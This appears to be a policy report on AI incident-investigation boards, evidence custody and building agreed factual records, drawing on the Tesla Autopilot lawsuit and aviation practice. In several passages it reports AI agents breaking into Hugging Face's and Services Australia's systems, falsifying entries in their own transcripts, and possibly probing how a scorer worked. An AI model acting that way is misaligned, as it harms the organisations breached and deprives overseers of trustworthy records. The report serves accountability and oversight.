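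**Powers and independence.** Of the three proposals in the table, only Markey's includes compulsory powers. Fixed terms would also make its board harder to dismiss than the old one, but its seats could still go unfilled. CISA has had no leader since January 2025, and Rosenzweig notes that Senate opposition could defeat the latest nominee. The ROOT CAUSE Act would put its board inside CISA, which repeats what Greene considers the biggest mistake. Utah has a different problem, because its officials would investigate products that their own office had agreed to exempt from the rules.

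**Confidentiality and publication.** The reporting hub would let people hide their identities from everyone except its staff. Only government agencies could see sensitive details of an AI system, and the public would get a less detailed version. Utah's companies would pledge to publish an investigation's findings. Both rules make sense because an early report may be wrong, whereas investigators have tested their findings. A board could keep evidence confidential while it works and publish its conclusions at the end, but it would still have to decide how much of the evidence to publish with them.

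**Enforcement.** The hub's promise of safety to companies that report incidents is limited. Croxton and colleagues suggest that staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retribution against those companies. A company's lawyer would probably want stronger protection. Markey's bill separates investigation from enforcement, but Congress could still provide for both. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would require companies to report serious incidents and set penalties of up to $20 million a day for violations, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB and the prosecutors worked side by side.

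**Funding.** Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year. An investigating board would also need computing power. If it relied on the company under investigation to provide this, as the METR and Redwood researchers relied on OpenAI, it would be less independent than its statute implied. The board's staff would also need useful work between major incidents. Greene suggests copying the NTSB, whose staff track recommendations and study accident trends.

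Two other federal proposals sound similar but would serve different purposes. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) lists among measures for testing models before release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An assessor hired by the company it assesses lacks the independence of a public board, even if it is competent.

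Researchers have written more about the information a board would need than about the board itself. Sidhu and colleagues, for example, propose monitoring guidelines and a template for incident reports, but not an institution to investigate incidents.

Markey's bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act were both in committee in November. If they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

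### How far the comparison with aviation goes

Supporters of these bodies nearly always cite aviation. Lauren Zabierek, a former CISA official, told Hanson, "When a plane crashes, we investigate the incident thoroughly," and added that software has no standing equivalent. Michelle Sipics, who wrote the Utah framework, credits investigations with much of the long-term improvement in air safety.

However, aviation accidents are unusually easy to investigate because there are relatively few manufacturers and airlines, large aircraft carry standard recorders, and a crash is hard to hide.

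AI compares well on the first of these. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act's July version would have covered only about five companies, so a board could get to know the main developers well. But it could not know all of the thousands of organisations that use AI systems, some of which, like the Dutch tax authority, build their own.

The lack of visible crashes is a more serious problem, because AI incidents can go unnoticed. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into didn't notice until Anthropic told them. OpenAI's agents also breached a statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said that the company told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox (Johnson, citing the BBC). A board can't investigate an incident it has never heard of. Companies can't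 rely on software to find every problem, either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Supporters can reply that aviation once faced a version of this problem, because near misses leave no wreckage. Aviation collects them through a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and Croxton and colleagues used that system as one of their models. Their hub could find cases for Markey's board to investigate, so the two would work better together than either would alone. But AI developers would also have to search their logs, because unlike a pilot who reports a near miss, they may not already know that an incident happened.

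Those logs differ between companies and can be enormous. A flight recorder covers one aircraft, whereas Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts. Some of OpenAI's agents had also falsified entries in their own records, a problem crash investigators don't face. The supporters' best answer is that governments can require better records. After the Microsoft intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to customers' business data, keep the logs for at least six months and provide them free of charge. Legislators could set a similar standard for AI agents without waiting for a board.

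After a crash, investigators can examine another aircraft of the same type, but an AI developer may alter or withdraw a model within weeks. CISA had a similar problem in the Microsoft case, when it tried to recreate the intrusion but could not reproduce the first step because it did not have the stolen key. A board would therefore need the power to make a developer preserve the model and the software around it.

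Trade secrets are a weaker objection than they seem. Uber's engineers explained their proprietary software to the NTSB, and Microsoft briefed a board that included an executive from another technology company. The resulting reports still heavily criticised both companies. But the more a board relies on secret evidence, the more readers have to trust it, so it matters who can appoint and remove its members.

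Greene also notes that an air accident usually has a clear end, whereas a cyber intrusion may still be going on when investigators arrive, and their questions can distract the people trying to stop it. He would therefore make the board wait until the intrusion is contained. Waiting makes sense for interviews, but evidence may be lost in the meantime. In the Microsoft case, companies commonly kept logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier than Microsoft's published date of 15 May. To avoid both problems, a board could order companies on the first day to preserve their records, then interview people later.

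## How to build one factual record when the parties disagree

An order to preserve records helps only if investigators can later show that nobody removed or changed anything. Otherwise the parties end up arguing about whether the records are genuine instead of what happened, and each can dismiss the evidence it dislikes.

### Custody of the evidence

A retention order makes a company suspend its routine deletion. A second copy held by a court or the police preserves the evidence even if the company loses or alters its own.

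Investigators can detect changes to a file with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. An investigator can hash a log on the first day and leave the hash with an outsider. Anyone who receives the log later can hash it again and check that the two hashes match. A hash reveals practically nothing about a file's contents, so a developer could hand over hashes of confidential transcripts at once and argue about access to the transcripts later.

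A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since someone hashed it. It would not have exposed the entries that OpenAI's agents falsified as they worked, or any transcripts that a company left out.

The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* shows what can happen without these precautions. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked vehicle and the couple beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

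Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a file of camera video and other data. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

The police missed an early chance to get the snapshot. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts, reports that Corporal David Riso asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. Riso testified that the lawyer told him to write a letter instead, and told him what to put in it. Tesla sent him call logs and an owner's manual, but not the snapshot.

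The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla said it had searched its servers using the two identifiers it normally used to file snapshots, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

The evidence survived because there was a copy outside Tesla's control, on the car's computers, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept for five years. The plaintiffs obtained the computers in August 2024. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer, Alan Moore, later testified that this starts automatic processes, such as software updates, which could have put the snapshot at risk. The computer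 had already been on at least once since the crash, during a police visit to a Tesla service centre in June 2019. A technician swore that he had not powered it up that day, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence against it.

The plaintiffs' experts worked from a full copy of the computer's memory instead. A hacker known as greentheonly found the key data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Electrek reports that the experts also recovered the file's hash and its exact location on Tesla's server. The plaintiffs could then request that specific file and check that Tesla had produced the original.

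Electrek calls this lying, but the court did not. The plaintiffs alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the server copy, and an Autopilot engineer testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Judge Beth Bloom found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld or tried to destroy evidence. The plaintiffs had asked her to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, which requires very strong proof of bad faith. Her ruling means that they did not prove a cover-up, but it does not establish that there was none.

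She also refused to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective, a sanction courts can impose on a party that disobeys orders to produce evidence. That sanction might have ended the lawsuit, but it would not have shown what caused the crash.

The recovered data settled much of what the car had detected, but the parties still disagreed about what it meant. A video made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that separate radar data put the first detection at more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds away. The two sides also drew different conclusions from the video, which could both be true. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that it proved an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said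 it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's appeal, lists it as pending on its page about the case, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). No ruling appears to have followed.

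Future investigators may not be able to recover crash data this way. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to the data, and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today.

### The ethical black box

Investigators would depend less on such rescues if machines kept a protected record from the start. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. The recorder would securely store the robot's sensor data, its control system's decisions and the commands sent to its motors.

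A recorder for an AI agent would overwrite old data, as an aircraft's flight recorder does. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may hold only 30 seconds. An AI agent's recorder would need to hold more, because OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on their main board for more than two days before they broke into Hugging Face's servers. It would also have to store its data where the agent could not change it.

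The RoboTIPS project tested the recorder in mock accidents. Unlike in a real accident, the organisers know what happened and can check the investigators' answer. In the pilot, the investigators correctly worked out the robot's role.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test. A volunteer playing Paul, a warehouse worker, wore a powered frame that helps with lifting. Paul scuffled with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. Later, while Paul was working alone, a box fell on him. Two volunteer investigators who had not seen the events interviewed the witnesses and studied the recorder's data.

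The witnesses disagreed about the second accident. Paul said the frame had stopped responding, while his manager thought he had been upset and moved the wrong way. The data supported Paul, as every reading dropped to zero when he fell because the organisers had cut the power as planned.

The investigators had less success with the scuffle. The recorder showed no movement of the frame's arms, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his colleague. But a fault had stopped it from capturing muscle sensor data, so the investigators had low confidence in that conclusion.

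This evidence is encouraging, but the researchers tested their own invention with only two investigators. They also had no comparison team working without the recorder's data, so the test can't show how much the recorder improved on interviews alone.

### Agreeing on the method first

Even undisputed data can lead to rival expert reports. Environmental negotiators use joint fact-finding to avoid this: the parties choose the questions, experts and methods together before anyone knows the answers. A party that helped design a study will find it harder to reject the result. Tesla and the plaintiffs did something similar on a small scale when they agreed on terms for greentheonly to examine the Autopilot data.

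A well-documented case comes from Prince William Sound in Alaska, where the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989 and spilled oil. Oil companies, government agencies, local businesses and residents all wanted to prevent another spill but disagreed about which safety measures worked. They formed a joint steering committee, which hired one team of analysts to model the risk.

Merrick and colleagues, who built the model, estimated in *The Prince William Sound Risk Assessment* (2002) that existing measures had cut the risk of a spill by 75%, and that further measures could reduce the frequency of accidents by another 68%. One recommendation was to station a more powerful tug at the entrance to the sound. The parties then spent millions of dollars on measures based on the results.

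The percentages depend partly on expert judgement, and the parties' agreement doesn't make them accurate. But former opponents acted on a single study, which seldom happens when there are rival studies.

This approach would suit the dispute over why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and the outside researchers agreed on seven questions in advance, but the published terms mention no role for Hugging Face. All three could agree on a rerun of the exercises to test the agents' motive, and each would first write down what result it expected and what would change its mind.

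A joint study would be harder to arrange after a death. In Alaska the parties were mainly trying to reduce future risk, and they had to keep sharing the same waters. A company facing prosecution has much more to lose from a joint study, and a bereaved family may not be able to afford an expert to help design one.

### Writing down each claim

A report can make disagreement easier to handle if it lists each claim separately, with its source, the investigator's confidence and any dissent. It should also label which claims investigators observed and which they inferred. A table for the Hugging Face attack might look like this.

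| Claim | Type | Source | Confidence | Dissent or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Observation, partly sorted by AI | Wijk and colleagues, using OpenAI's data | High for the scale, moderate for the exact numbers | None known |
| An agent shared working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July | Observation | Both August reports | High | The researchers counted two credentials, OpenAI 14 |
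| Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts | Observation | Wijk and colleagues | High as a minimum | OpenAI says that the tampering it saw did not affect logs its graders or monitors use |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Inference | An AI model's classification of 100 agents' reasoning | Moderate | OpenAI says they wanted solutions |
| On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Observation | OpenAI | High, because the admission embarrasses OpenAI | Nobody has explained their reasons |

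Someone who accepts OpenAI's explanation of the motive can still accept the other four rows. The table also shows that most of the evidence came from one company.

Wijk and colleagues already do some of this. They mark whether each quotation from an agent is verbatim or paraphrased, and tell readers where they have reconstructed a time. Their AI classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories in a chart and explained why.

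One of them, Ajeya Cotra, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators too. She thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can. That seems too optimistic, because AI agents did most of the reading for the report and, as she acknowledges, the researchers did not publish the prompts or code they used. With the prompts, outsiders could at least check whether the researchers had asked the agents leading questions.

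The report should also include the parties' comments. NTSB parties can submit their own proposed findings, but the Hugging Face report does not reproduce OpenAI's comments on the drafts. Readers can't tell from a redaction statement which of the researchers' changes corrected a mistake and which softened a criticism, but they could tell from those comments.

Finally, investigators should log every correction with its date, the old wording and the reason. Microsoft left a false account of its stolen key uncorrected for six months. Smaller errors also matter, because later writers copy them. Electrek, for instance, reported that Tesla produced the snapshot file only after a subpoena in May 2025, but Bloom wrote on 14 April that the plaintiffs had received all the evidence they had requested.

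### How often analysts agree

Investigators need to know how much a finding about causes depends on who made it. Researchers have tested this by having separate analysts examine the same accident.

In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (2008), Paul O'Connor studied 123 American naval aviators training as safety officers. Each analysed one of two real accidents, choosing from 147 possible human causes, such as "checklist error" or "overconfidence". Two experts had identified 21 causes in one accident and 26 in the other.

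The aviators agreed with the experts significantly more often than chance on only six of the 21 causes and nine of the 26. The six may be too many, because another table in the paper implies that most aviators rejected two of them. The aviators split evenly on one cause the experts had identified, an ignored warning. They agreed much more about which causes did not apply, but that was easier because most of the 147 had nothing to do with either accident.

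These were students on a four-week course, and many of the categories overlapped. But experts do not necessarily do much better. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* compared analyses by 30 experts using AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, AcciNet. Across 360 comparisons, correlations were only weak to moderate for all three methods. CAST gave significantly more consistent results between analysts than the other two. This is a reason to be cautious about Stanton's preference for AcciMap in the Tempe case. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, found low agreement among both air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists.

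*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* had a better result. It found that 125 safety professionals classified causes reliably after two days of training, but they were sorting 95 causes that someone else had already extracted from accidents. The contrast suggests that analysts differ more over which causes to pick out than over how to label them.

An investigator could therefore have two teams list the causes separately before comparing notes, and then publish both lists. A cause that both teams found would deserve more confidence, though both could be wrong if they relied on the same faulty evidence. The studies are also a reason not to assume bad faith when a company and its critics disagree about causes, because analysts with nothing at stake often disagree too.

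### The least that the parties will concede

A record that every party accepts may contain only the facts that none of them can still deny. Cruise's admitted statement of facts covered only what the charge required. In the Tesla case, both sides now accept that the company had the snapshot all along, but they still disagree about whether anyone hid it, so a record limited to agreed facts would omit that question.

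Supporters of recorded dissent reply that investigators don't need agreement on every finding, because they can publish what the evidence supports and print the objections beside it. Bloom's order does roughly this, setting out the plaintiffs' accusation of deceit and Tesla's claim of a reasonable mistake before finding negligence. The Dutch parliamentary committee also printed both a memo's account of what a top official had decided and her sworn denial.

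The reply is convincing as long as the parties can object to a finding but not block it. Investigators should also require each dissent to cite evidence or point to a specific flaw in the reasoning. Otherwise a company could dispute every line without supporting its objections, and readers would struggle to spot the ones that matter.

Recorded dissent can't help with questions outside an investigation's scope, such as how OpenAI handled the early warnings, because there is no finding to dispute. The best time to prevent such gaps is when the parties set the scope. Hugging Face, for example, might have insisted on asking why the test continued after 27 June.
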